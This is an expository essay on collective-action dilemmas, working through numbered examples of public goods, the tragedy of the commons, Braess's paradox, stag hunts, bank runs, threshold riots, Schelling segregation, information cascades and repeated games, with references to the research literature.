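Suppose ten people each have 10 units of money and can put any amount into a common pot. An organiser doubles what is in the pot and divides it equally among all ten, including those who put nothing in. A unit in the pot becomes 2 units, of which its giver gets back 0.2. If a person contributes c and the ten together contribute C, that person ends up with

10 − c + 0.2C

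Each unit a person contributes leaves that person 0.8 worse off and the other nine 1.8 better off in total. Each person therefore does best for themselves by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. If each person gives either everything or nothing, the results are as follows.

| Number who give everything | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
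| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 12 | 22 |
| 9 | 18 | 28 |
| 10 | 20 | – |

If all ten people give, each ends with 20, twice as much as if nobody gives. But a person who gives nothing while the other nine give ends with 28. If only six give, each of them ends with 12, which is still more than the 10 they would have if nobody gave, but any one of them could gain another 8 by giving nothing while the other five still give.

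Parfit called cases like this "Contributor's Dilemmas" and thought they were extremely common. Often the contribution is self-restraint. Each fisherman on an overfished sea may do better by trying to catch more. Each soldier in a battle may be safer if he runs, though more die if all run than if none do.

### Olson on large groups

The pot is a public good, a benefit that nobody can feasibly withhold from some members of a group while others enjoy it. In the mid-twentieth century, many social scientists assumed that people with a common interest would act together to further it. The economist Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a common interest does not guarantee this, even if all the members are rational and agree on both the goal and how to reach it. When a group achieves a common goal, every member benefits, including those who did nothing, so the goal is a public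 good for that group.

One of Olson's examples is a group of property owners who want a tax cut. Suppose a lobbying campaign would cost $30,000 and save them $300,000 in total. An owner with more than a tenth of the property would gain by paying for the entire campaign alone. If there are five equal owners, each saves $60,000, so any one of them has a reason to pay. If there are a hundred, each saves only $3,000 and nobody does. In general, a member has a reason to provide the good alone if

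F > C / V

where F is the member's share of the group's total gain, V is that gain and C is the cost.

Olson called a group with at least one such member "privileged". A "latent" group, at the other extreme, is so large that nobody notices whether any one member has contributed. In groups between these extremes, members do notice and may stop contributing if others stop, and Olson thought such a group might or might not provide the good. He gave three reasons why larger groups do worse: each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, it is less likely that a few members would gain enough to provide the good among themselves, and the costs of organising are higher.

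Even a privileged group usually buys too little lobbying. The largest owner stops spending when another dollar of lobbying would save that owner less than a dollar, however much it would save the rest. The smaller owners already benefit from what the largest has paid for, so they may have no reason to add anything. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested it could help explain why large countries carry a disproportionate share of the costs of alliances such as NATO.

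A latent group can still act if it has what Olson called selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. In the ten-person game, a fine of 9 for giving nothing would make giving everything better than giving nothing. Taxation works this way, and Olson remarked that no major modern state had been able to support itself with voluntary payments, despite its citizens' patriotism. He argued that most labour unions likewise needed some form of compulsory membership, and that large lobbies attracted members by offering other services, with lobbying as a by-product of those services.

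Ostrom writes in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The label is a little unfair, because he made an exception for small groups. His emphasis on group size is the weaker part of his case.

In the game with the pot, even a group of three can fail, because a unit contributed returns only 0.67 to its giver. Growth also doesn't always weaken the incentive to contribute. If each unit paid for a flood-warning service brings 0.2 to every resident, however many there are, residents of a town of a thousand have the same incentive to contribute as residents of a hamlet of ten. Failure is no more likely in the town, but the town loses 200 in benefits for each unit that nobody contributes, while the hamlet loses 2.

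Olson knew of this difficulty. He distinguished benefits that members must divide from benefits that newcomers can enjoy without taking anything from the rest, and noted that groups seeking the second kind usually welcome new members. In a footnote he granted that someone who would gain by providing such a good alone would still gain after millions of others had joined. He dismissed this as trivial in practice because he assumed that the goods large groups want cost more than any one member's share is worth. That assumption may well be true of most lobbies and unions, but it does not follow from their size.

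His evidence on group size is thin. He cites John James's finding that, in a large bank, subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members, while those that did not averaged 14. But a bank decides how large to make its committees, so this shows what managers believe about small groups and is little evidence of whether members of large ones would contribute.

The political scientist Russell Hardin raised problems with selective incentives, according to notes on his work at adambrown.info. If a lobby attracts members with cheap insurance, for example, a rival that sells the same insurance without lobbying can charge less. And if the lobbying is only a by-product, it is unclear why the group organised at all.

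### Hardin's pasture

People can also take too much from something they share. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Hardin (1968) described "a pasture open to all". A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, which Hardin put at nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 in damage from the extra grazing, because all the herders share it. So he adds another animal, and so does everyone else, until the pasture is ruined. Hardin took the example from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd, who wondered why cattle on English commons were "so puny and stunted", as Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons* recounts.

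Taken literally, Hardin's numbers do not produce a tragedy, because a gain of 1 and a loss of 1 cancel out for the herders as a group. The damage has to be larger than the gain. If an extra animal does damage of 2, shared equally among ten herders, its owner has a net gain of 0.8 and the other nine lose 1.8 between them, the same figures as for withholding a unit from the pot.

Hardin's claim that each herder is compelled to add animals "without limit" is too strong if the number of herders is fixed. Suppose five herders share a pasture, and each animal is worth 120 minus the total number of animals grazing there. Their combined earnings are highest with 12 animals each, when all 60 animals are worth 60 apiece and each herder earns 720. But if four of them keep to 12, the fifth does best with 36 animals and earns 1,296. The equilibrium is 20 animals each, worth 20 apiece. Each herder then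 earns 400, far less than 720, but adding a twenty-first animal would lower that herder's earnings further.

The pasture comes much closer to ruin if newcomers can join. With 23 herders, each keeps five animals at equilibrium, and each animal is worth 5. Each herder therefore earns 25, and the pasture yields 575 in total, less than a sixth of its 3,600 maximum.

Much of Hardin's argument depends on the pasture being "open to all". He assumed that nobody could limit the herds or keep outsiders away. That describes open access, but many real commons belonged to villages that limited herds and excluded outsiders, as Elinor Ostrom later documented. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) conceded that his biggest mistake was leaving out the word "unmanaged".

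Open access is often a rule that people have made and can change. In *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, Hardin describes how Leominster, Massachusetts, covered its downtown parking meters with plastic bags one December and made parking free until after Christmas. The city council had turned scarce parking spaces into a commons when demand for them was highest.

### Braess's paradox

In these examples, people take too much or give too little. In an example the mathematician Dietrich Braess published in 1968, drivers simply choose the quickest way to work, and a new road makes every journey longer. The version below uses the same figures as *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a page from HEGL, a geometry lab at Heidelberg University.

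Every morning, 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city. They can go through town A or town B, and each route has one narrow road and one wide one:

- Through A, the narrow road comes first and the wide road second.
- Through B, the wide road comes first and the narrow road second.

A wide road always takes 45 minutes. A narrow road takes x/100 minutes when x drivers use it. In equilibrium, 2,000 drivers take each route, so every trip takes 20 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, for a total of 65 minutes.

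The authorities now open a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. A driver can take the narrow road to A, cross to B and take the other narrow road into the city. The first driver to try this gets there in 20 + 0 + 20 = 40 minutes. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes only 40 minutes, while a wide one takes 45, so each driver does best to use both narrow roads, whatever the others do. When they all do, every trip takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who goes back to either old route needs 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

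With these numbers, the drivers are in a prisoner's dilemma with 4,000 players. Each would save 15 minutes if they all ignored the link, but any one driver could then get to work in 40 minutes by using it.

The link would reduce total travel time if few enough drivers used it. The first driver to switch saves 25 minutes and delays each of the 2,000 drivers on the second narrow road by a hundredth of a minute, or 20 minutes in total, for a net gain of 5 minutes. As more drivers switch, the saving shrinks and the delay grows, until the two are equal after about 500 drivers. If exactly 500 drivers used the link, the average trip would last just under 65 minutes. But drivers keep switching past 500 because each one still saves time by doing so. The last driver to switch saves 5 minutes and delays the others by a total of about 40 minutes.

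This driver delays each of the others by 0.6 seconds, which no one would notice. Parfit thought it a serious mistake to conclude that such an act does no harm. People can impose large losses on one another through many effects that are each too small for anyone to perceive or complain about.

The paradox also depends on the amount of traffic. With 2,000 drivers, the link would cut everyone's trip from 55 minutes to 40, and it lengthens trips only when there are more than 3,000 drivers. *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) emphasises that the paradox arises only if drivers choose their routes independently. An authority that assigned the routes could leave the link empty.

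### How large can the loss be?

Computer scientists measure this kind of loss by the "price of anarchy". For traffic, this is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total possible if someone directed every driver. In the example with the link, the drivers spend 320,000 minutes in equilibrium, and the lowest possible total is 258,750, when 500 of them use the link. The price of anarchy is therefore about 1.24.

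Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that if the delay on every road is a linear function of its traffic (ax + b, with neither constant negative), drivers who each choose their own fastest route never spend more than a third longer on the road in total than perfectly directed drivers would. This holds for a network of any shape and for any amount of traffic.

Lecture notes from Georgia Tech show that a much older example, devised by the economist Arthur Pigou, reaches the limit exactly. Two roads lead to the same place. One always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower than the first, so everyone takes it and everyone needs an hour. If half of the drivers took the first road, they would still need an hour, but the other half would need only 30 minutes. The average would fall from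 60 minutes to 45, a ratio of 4/3.

Economists had known since the nineteenth century that drivers do not bear the delays they cause others, and had no particular reason to expect the loss to be small. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) calls the result a "welcome surprise".

The bound assumes linear delays, though. If the second road in Pigou's example takes x¹⁰ hours, so that it stays fast until it is nearly full, everyone still takes it and needs an hour. Sending a fifth of the drivers along the other road would bring the average down to about 17 minutes. As delays get steeper, the ratio grows without limit. The theorem also assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. If each one is large enough to affect the delays noticeably, as a haulage company with a big fleet might be, the limit for linear delays rises to 2.5 or slightly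 more.

The other examples have no such limit. In the game with the pot, the players end up with half of what they could have had because the organiser doubles the money. If he multiplied it by nine, they would still contribute nothing and would end up with a ninth. On the pasture, the loss grows as more herders arrive. People ignore the costs they impose on others in all of these examples, but whether the result is a nuisance or a disaster depends on how quickly those costs grow.

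### A theory that everyone follows successfully

Parfit asked what such cases imply for theories about how people ought to act. He called a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" if it is certain that, when everyone in a group follows it successfully, each person will achieve the aims it sets less well than if no one had followed it. The theory that each person should do whatever is best for himself fits this description in every prisoner's dilemma. When both robbers follow it successfully, each serves more time than if neither had.

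This can also happen to people who are not acting out of self-interest. Parfit imagined two parents who cannot communicate, each of whom can save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater one. If each saves their own, both children suffer the greater harm. This happens because the parents have different aims. If each had wanted as little harm as possible to the two children together, each would have saved the other's child. Two robbers who both wanted the highest combined payoff would also stay silent, since silence gives a total of 6 rather than 5 if the other is silent, and 5 rather than 2 if the other confesses. Parfit showed that a theory that gives everyone the same aims can never be self-defeating in his sense. If a group's choices bring about the best possible outcome, no member could have improved on it by choosing differently, so each of them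 has followed the theory.

Parfit did not think that the prisoner's dilemma refutes the self-interest theory. Each robber did better for himself by confessing, and the other's confession hurt him. The theory is about what is rational for an individual, and it succeeds at that. Parfit added that self-interested people who had to choose one code of conduct for everybody would choose some version of morality instead.

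Parfit was stricter about morality, because he thought a moral theory should also work when everyone follows it. Common-sense morality requires parents to put their own children first, so it fails this test when poor fishermen overfish a declining stock to feed their families. Parfit proposed revising it so that each fisherman ought to limit his catch if he believes that enough others will do so to leave their children better off than if nobody did. In *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, Budolfson (2024) rejects the test, arguing that even a correct morality can sometimes leave everyone worse off by its own standards.

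## Can an unwanted outcome arise without a conflict of interest?

Parfit's proof shows that people who share the same aims are never certain to do worse by pursuing them, but they still may. They can miss an outcome that all of them prefer because they doubt one another or because nobody is willing to go first.

### The stag hunt

The simplest case is the stag hunt, named after a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). In the passage, hunters can catch a deer only if each keeps to his post, and a hare runs past one of them. In the two-player version, each hunter sets out in the morning without seeing the other. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch hares alone.

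| | B hunts stag | B hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 3 |
| **A hunts hares** | A 3, B 0 | A 3, B 3 |

A does best by matching B's choice. If B hunts stag, hunting stag gives A 5 rather than 3, and if B hunts hares, hunting hares gives A 3 rather than 0. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, and the one in which both hunt hares is Pareto-worse. If the hunters agree to hunt stag and each believes the other, neither can gain by breaking the agreement, whereas each robber could.

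How confident must A be? If p is the probability that B hunts stag, then hunting stag gives A an average of 5p, and hares give 3 for certain. Stag is the better bet only if

p > 3/5

So a hunter who thinks it 55% likely that the other will turn up should go after hares, even though both would prefer the stag. The better the safe option is, the more confident a hunter needs to be to go after the stag. If hares were worth 4, A would need to be more than 80% sure that B would turn up.

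Large groups need much more trust. Suppose the payoffs are the same, but surrounding the stag takes ten hunters, and each thinks that any one of the others is 95% likely to turn up, independently of the rest. The chance that all nine others turn up is 63%, just enough for each hunter to join the stag hunt. If the hunt needs an eleventh hunter, the chance falls to just under 60%, and everyone hunts hares instead.

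Even if A is sure that B wants the stag, suspecting that B has doubts about A is enough to make A give up on it. Rival states that arm only because each fears the other (the security dilemma) may be in this position, and some people also see the race to build advanced AI as a stag hunt.

### Bank runs

In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, Diamond and Dybvig (1983) showed that the customers of a sound bank face this kind of choice. In *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, Diamond (2007) works through the model with numbers.

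A hundred people each deposit $1 in a bank, which invests the money for two years. Each dollar grows to $2 after two years, but is worth only $1 if the bank cashes it in after one. Twenty-five depositors will need their money after one year, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so they would all like some insurance against being among the 25. The bank provides it by promising $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one year and about $1.81 to anyone who waits two.

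If only those 25 withdraw early, the bank pays out $32. The other $68 grows to $136, which gives each of the 75 who waited $1.81. Since that is more than $1.28, they were right to wait, and this is an equilibrium.

But suppose that everyone expects everyone else to withdraw after a year. The bank can raise only $100, enough to pay 78 people in full. A depositor who waits will get nothing, so it is best to join the queue, and a run is also an equilibrium. Even the people at the front are no better off than they would have been without a panic. Diamond and Dybvig add that all the depositors do worse than if the bank had never existed, because they get an uncertain payment that averages $1. By investing alone, each could have had $1 for certain after one year, or $2 after two.

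A depositor who can wait should do so if she expects less than 56.25% of all depositors to withdraw, and should withdraw too if she expects more. The bank can therefore survive the expectation that 31 of the 75 patient depositors will panic, but not 32.

Diamond argues that a run needs a trigger that nearly all depositors see and believe the others have seen, because a run requires such a large shift in expectations. A newspaper story about the bank's troubles is enough, even if many readers know it is false, because they may expect others to act on it. Accurate information about the bank is therefore not enough to protect it, since depositors also need to know what the others will do. Diamond even sees a case for a large lobby, because passers-by who see a queue on the street may conclude that a run has begun.

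Deposit insurance works by removing each depositor's reason to care what the others do. If depositors are sure that the government will pay them if the bank can't, the patient ones wait to withdraw, and the government never has to pay.

In some bank runs, depositors have conflicting interests. On an older view, which Diamond and Dybvig trace to the economist Irving Fisher, depositors run because the bank's assets have lost value and each tries to leave the loss to somebody else. Such losses can also combine with a loss of confidence. If the investments in Diamond's example returned $1.50 instead of $2, waiting would still pay as long as nobody panicked, but the bank could survive only 9 expected panickers instead of 31. Bad news about a bank can thus set off a run that the news alone would not justify.

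### A riot that depends on one person

Unlike the hunters and depositors, who have to guess what the others will do, people in a crowd can watch before they decide. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must have joined before that person's benefits from joining outweigh the costs. In a riot, for example, the risk of arrest falls as the number of rioters grows. Thresholds vary because people differ in how much they want to riot and how much they fear arrest.

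Imagine 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0, one a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 are rioting.

Suppose somebody whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1. The first person still breaks the window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one.

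The average threshold has risen from 49.50 to 49.51, and the people in the two crowds want almost exactly the same things. A newspaper would probably still blame the first event on a crowd of radicals and the second on a lone troublemaker watched by respectable citizens. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

An evenly spaced set of thresholds is unusually sensitive to small changes, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve of thresholds with an average of 25. About six people riot when the standard deviation is just under 12.2, but nearly all of them do when it is just over. He could find no sociological reason for the jump, which comes purely from how many others each person waits for before joining.

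Chance and friendship also affect how many people riot. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city whose residents have evenly spaced thresholds, more than half of the crowds will produce no rioters or just one, often because they contain nobody with a threshold of 0. In simulations where people paid more attention to their friends than to strangers, the crowd in which everyone had rioted most often produced a single rioter.

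Granovetter used this to reinterpret a finding about the American riots of the 1960s. Seymour Spilerman had found that the number and severity of disorders in a city depended mainly on the size of its black population, and hardly at all on local conditions. Spilerman thought that larger communities had more people disposed to riot. Granovetter pointed out that they would also have had more incidents that could turn into a riot. If each incident has a 10% chance of doing so, a city with ten incidents has a 65% chance of at least one riot, even if its residents are no angrier than those of a city with one incident. He offered this as a possible mechanism and did not test it.

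Thresholds can also prevent something that everybody wants. One of Granovetter's examples is a boring lecture that people don't leave because too few others have left. If all 100 listeners want to leave, but each will do so only after somebody else has, they all stay to the end.

### Separation that nobody asked for

Granovetter took the idea of thresholds from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had used it to study when people leave a neighbourhood. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), Schelling asked what happens when people are willing to live in a mixed area but don't want their own group to be outnumbered.

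A small example shows how the sorting works. Twelve households live in a ring around a park, six of type X and six of type O. Each is content if at least one of its two next-door neighbours is of its own type. They start in this order, with the last house next to the first:

X X O X X X O O X O O O

Only two households are discontented, the O in the third house and the X in the ninth. They exchange houses:

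X X X X X X O O O O O O

Everyone is now content, and the park has an X side and an O side. The average share of a household's neighbours who are its own type has risen from 50% to 83%. Eight households have no neighbour of the other type, up from two. Yet no household asked for more than half, and all would have been content if pairs of X and pairs of O had alternated around the park.

This starting order makes the sorting unusually quick. Schelling began with random orders. He placed 35 stars and 35 zeros in a line, each representing a person who wanted at least half of their eight nearest neighbours to be of their own kind. At first 26 people were dissatisfied. They moved one by one to the nearest place that would satisfy them, which made some of the others dissatisfied, and those people then moved too. After two rounds everyone was satisfied, 81.5% of neighbours were alike, and 30 of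 the 70 people had no neighbours of the other kind.

Each move satisfies the mover, but it also changes the mix of neighbours for everyone nearby. When a star leaves a place where stars are scarce, the remaining stars there have one fewer neighbour like themselves and may leave too. Its arrival among other stars makes that place more attractive to stars and less attractive to zeros.

Schelling found the same pattern with pieces representing people on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns. The degree of segregation depended heavily on what share of similar neighbours people wanted. When they wanted half of their neighbours to be like themselves, they ended up with four-fifths or more. When they wanted about a third, they ended up with less than 60%, which is only slight segregation.

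Even people who like mixed areas can end up in this position. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) reviews such models, which James Sakoda had begun to develop before Schelling, and explains that a preference for not being in the minority is enough to start the sorting. The sorting is also hard to undo, because a person who would like some neighbours of the other type will move close to the boundary, but not across it to live among strangers. Several people could cross together and keep one another company, but somebody has to go first, which puts them in much the same position as the hunters.

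### How much of real segregation does this explain?

Schelling did not claim that his model explained most of American segregation. He left out organised discrimination and the separation of rich from poor, and granted that individual choice might rank only third, behind them, as a social concern.

Segregation in the United States is still high. In *Racial Residential Segregation in the United States*, Logan and Parman (2025) calculate a dissimilarity index of 0.59 between Black and White residents in 2020. This means 59% of either group would have to move to a different census tract for the two to be evenly spread.

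Researchers have tested Schelling's work mostly by looking for tipping points. In a separate model of a single neighbourhood, he had shown that a small rise in the minority share could drive out the most reluctant white residents, whose departure would drive out others. Card, Mas and Rothstein, in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, examined census tracts from 1970 to 2000 and found tipping in most cities, at minority shares of between 5% and 20%. But Easterly, in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, used tract data from the same period and found that the tipping model largely failed, because white residents left the whitest neighbourhoods at a higher rate than they left mixed ones.

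The most detailed test supports the model of neighbours on a board better than the tipping model. *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change* (Davis, Easton and Thies, 2025) covers more than 100 metropolitan areas over the same three decades. Minority and white areas formed large clusters, and drastic racial change happened mostly at their edges. This is what we would expect if people cared about who lived nearby as well as who lived in their own tract.

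Davis and colleagues also explain why earlier estimates of tipping were so large. Card and colleagues had estimated that Chicago's tipping point in the 1970s was a minority share of 5.7%, beyond which white population growth fell by about 30 percentage points. When Davis and colleagues mapped the tracts, they found two different processes. White residents were leaving city neighbourhoods close to minority areas, while others were moving into remote, mostly white suburbs. Across all the cities, the tipping effect averaged only about 5% in urban tracts near minority clusters and was small or absent in urban tracts further away.

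Sorting by individual households still seems to have contributed a great deal to segregation in the early twentieth century. Shertzer and Walsh estimate in *Racial Sorting and the Emergence of Segregation in American Cities* that white departures in response to black arrivals can explain 34% of the rise in segregation in the 1910s and 50% in the 1920s.

These figures do not show that the people who left would have accepted a mixed area. Some may have wanted no black neighbours at all, in which case the outcome was much closer to what they wanted than in Schelling's examples. Surveys are better evidence. According to *Schelling segregation dynamics in densely-connected social network graphs* (2025), William Clark compared the model with Americans' stated preferences in 1991. Those preferences differed from the ones Schelling assumed but still produced segregation in the model.

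*The Schelling Model* (2012), an entry in an online notebook, praises the model for showing how individual actions can produce what nobody wants, but denies that it has anything to do with how American segregation began. That goes too far if Shertzer and Walsh are right about white flight. But Schelling's surprising claim is that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, and American history is a poor test of that claim because there was so much open discrimination.

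### Following the crowd

In all these cases, people care what others do because it affects what they will get. In an information cascade, other people's choices matter only as evidence. Two 1992 papers modelled this, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. In both models, according to the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), people decide one after another, and each has some private information and sees what earlier people chose.

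Suppose tourists arrive one at a time and choose between two restaurants, North and South. One is better, and at the start either is equally likely to be the better one. Each tourist has a private tip that is right 70% of the time. Tourists can see where earlier tourists went, but not what tips they had. Both restaurants have plenty of tables, and everyone wants the better meal.

The first tourist follows her tip and goes to, say, North. The second can infer her tip from this. If his own tip is also for North, he goes there. If it is for South, the evidence is evenly balanced, so he tosses a coin.

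Suppose that he goes to North as well, and the third tourist has a tip for South. If North is better, the probability that the first two would both choose it is

0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595

If South is better, the probability that they would both choose North is

0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195

So before she considers her own tip, the chance that North is better is 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%. Her tip for South lowers it to 57%. That is still more than half, so she is right to ignore the tip and go to North.

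The fourth tourist knows that the third would have gone to North whatever her tip was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was in, so he goes to North too, as does everyone after him. The hundredth tourist sees 99 people in one restaurant, but their choices contain no more information than the first two did.

If the first two tourists choose different restaurants, the third is in the same position as the first, and the process starts again. But the chance that no cascade has begun after ten tourists is only about 0.04%.

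The cascade leads to the worse restaurant in 0.195 / 0.79, or 24.7%, of cases. Each follower still reasons well, since joining the crowd gives a 75% chance of the better meal, compared with 70% for following a private tip. But if 100 tourists had compared their tips and gone with the majority, they would have chosen wrongly less than once in ten thousand times.

The tourists' interests do conflict slightly. Later tourists would like earlier ones to follow their own tips, because they would learn more from those choices, but a tourist who did so against the crowd would reduce her own chance of a good meal. Her choice has an externality even though she doesn't mind where anyone else eats.

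Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasise that cascades are fragile. Suppose a newspaper recommends South, and its reviewer, like everyone else, is right 70% of the time. The chance that North is better falls to 57%, so the next tourist with a tip for South will go there. This is true however many people are already eating at North, because the cascade still rests on the same two tips. A custom that people follow because others do, such as driving on the right, is much harder to dislodge because it becomes more secure as more people adopt it.

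Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in 1997 with an experiment that Neill, in *Cascade Effects*, considers a clear application of the model. People took turns guessing which of two urns a ball had come from, using private information and earlier guesses. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses made one possible, and some led people to guess the wrong urn.

Longer experiments fit the theory less well. Under the theory, nearly every sequence of 40 people should have ended in a lasting cascade, but only 8 out of 116 did. People trusted their own information more than they should have if the theory were right. Those who went against the crowd made a worse bet for themselves, but they gave new evidence to people later in the sequence, so the group learned more. Cascades kept breaking up, and wrong ones tended to give way to right ones.

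## Does looking further ahead prevent the outcome?

Herders who think only about this year's grass will ruin a pasture sooner than herders who also care about next year's. In some games, people who plan far enough ahead avoid bad collective outcomes altogether, but in others foresight is not enough, and occasionally it makes things worse.

### A fish war with perfect foresight

Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, modelled two countries that fish the same sea and correctly predict each other's catches. Each year both countries take their catch, and the fish that remain breed. If they leave an amount R, the stock a year later is

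Rᵃ

where a is between 0 and 1, and an unfished sea holds a stock of 1. With a = 0.5, a remainder of 0.25 grows back to 0.5.

Each country has logarithmic utility, so a 1% larger catch adds the same satisfaction whether the catch is large or small. Each also has a discount factor b, the weight it gives next year's satisfaction relative to this year's. With b = 0.9, next year's satisfaction counts 90% as much as this year's.

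Suppose first that one manager runs both fleets and leaves a share s of the stock in the sea every year. Leaving 1% more fish would reduce this year's catch by s/(1 − s)%. It would make next year's stock a% larger, and if the fleets then caught all the extra fish, next year's catch would rise by a/(1 − s)%. That gain counts b times as much as the loss, so the two balance when

s/(1 − s) = ab/(1 − s), which gives s = ab

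With a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, the manager leaves 45% of the fish.

Now suppose that the countries plan separately and each catches a share h of the stock. If one of them leaves 1% more fish, it reduces its own catch by s/h%. Next year's stock is again a% larger, but the other country will catch its usual share h of the extra fish. Only the remaining 1 − h is there for the country that spared them, so the loss and the gain balance when

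s/h = ab(1 − h)/h, which gives s = ab(1 − h)

The two countries together catch 2h, so s is also equal to 1 − 2h. Combining the two equations gives

s = ab/(2 − ab)

With the same numbers, each country catches 35.5% of the stock, leaving only 29%. Each leaves less than the manager would because it knows the other will harvest part of whatever it spares.

| | Joint management | Separate planning |
|---|---|---|
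| Share left in the sea | 45% | 29% |
| Long-run stock | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Each country's long-run yearly catch | 0.124 | 0.103 |

When the countries plan separately, they end up catching 17% less than they could under joint management, although they take a larger share of the fish. They catch more in the early years, but even allowing for that, separate planning is as bad for each country as joint management with a tenth of every year's catch thrown away.

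Foresight helps, since countries that cared nothing about the future would catch every fish in the first year. But no amount of patience closes the gap between separate and joint management. Even if next year mattered almost as much as this year, the two countries would leave about 33% of the fish when acting separately, compared with 50% under joint management. More countries make the problem worse. *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) sets out the game for any number of countries. With ten countries and the original numbers, less than 8% of the fish would remain.

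The fish can even die out. *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) also considers a stock that grows at a constant rate. Suppose every tonne left in the sea becomes 1.15 tonnes a year later, and b is still 0.9. A joint manager would leave 90% of the fish, and the stock would grow by 3.5% a year. Two countries planning separately would leave 82%, and both would know from the start that the stock would shrink by about 6% a year until nothing was left.

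Amir and Nannerup's main result is that the countries would do better if they could not adjust their catches to the stock. If each had to fix all its future catches, in tonnes, at the beginning, neither could take any of the extra fish that the other spared. A country that spared fish would therefore get the full benefit, and both would leave 45%, as a joint manager would. Amir and Nannerup suggest that regulators could demand such plans and hold countries to them, but add that this works only if the stock grows predictably and one country's catch does not affect the price the other gets for its fish.

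Information about past catches can help, however. In Levhari and Mirman's model, the countries consider only how many fish are left, not who caught the others. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) lets them remember each other's catches and retaliate. Both follow a joint plan until one takes more than its share, and then they go back to fishing separately for good. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, this threat is enough to keep both countries to the best joint plan.

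*An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game* (Vespa, 2020) found little cooperation in a laboratory version of a shared resource, even when the incentives to cooperate were large. The most common behaviour fitted strategies that ignore the other player's past actions. Conserving a shared resource may not require sophisticated planning, however. In *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game*, pairs who followed simple rules of thumb ended up with about as much of the resource as in the best equilibrium.

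### When the future makes cooperation pay

The effect of retaliation is easier to see in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players face the robbers' choice, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, again and again with no fixed end. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. A player who defects gains 2 immediately, by getting 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later round, by getting 1 instead of 3. Cooperation therefore holds if

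2b/(1 − b) ≥ 2, which means b ≥ 1/2

Here b can be a discount factor, as in the fish war, or the probability that there will be another round. With b = 0.9, permanent cooperation is worth 30, while defecting brings 5 now and the equivalent of 9 later. With b = 0.3, defecting is worth more than cooperating. In this game, looking ahead can prevent the bad outcome, because a player who cared only about the present round would always defect.

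But players who look ahead can still do badly. If each expects the other to defect in every round, each can only lose by cooperating, so permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium however patient they are. According to the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets more on average than they could guarantee themselves. In this game, a player can guarantee 1 per round by defecting.

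Many of these equilibria are unfair or wasteful. With b = 0.9, for example, A could defect in every third round while B always cooperated. A would average 3.67 per round and B only 2. B would accept this if any protest led to permanent defection, which would give B only 1 per round. The theorem explains how cooperation is possible but can't be used to predict whether it will happen. The economist Jean Tirole called this abundance of equilibria an "embarrassment of riches".

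Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. The table shows the payoffs from the retaliating strategy and constant defection over the whole game when b = 0.9.

| | B retaliates | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A retaliates** | A 30, B 30 | A 9, B 14 |
| **A always defects** | A 14, B 9 | A 10, B 10 |

A should start by cooperating if there is more than a 6% chance that B will too. With b = 0.6, A would need to be more than 50% confident, and with b = 0.5, A would have to be certain. Patience therefore makes cooperation possible and also reduces the trust it requires.

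Experiments support this. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data on 2,415 people from 15 papers. Most played games in which each round had a fixed chance of being followed by another. By their seventh game, 49% of people cooperated in the first round if the payoffs and the chance of continuing allowed cooperation to be an equilibrium, compared with 14% if they did not.

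In three sets of experiments with a 7/8 chance of another round, cooperation was always an equilibrium, but the share of people who cooperated ranged from 30% to 86%, depending on the payoffs. The share was high only where players needed little confidence in each other.

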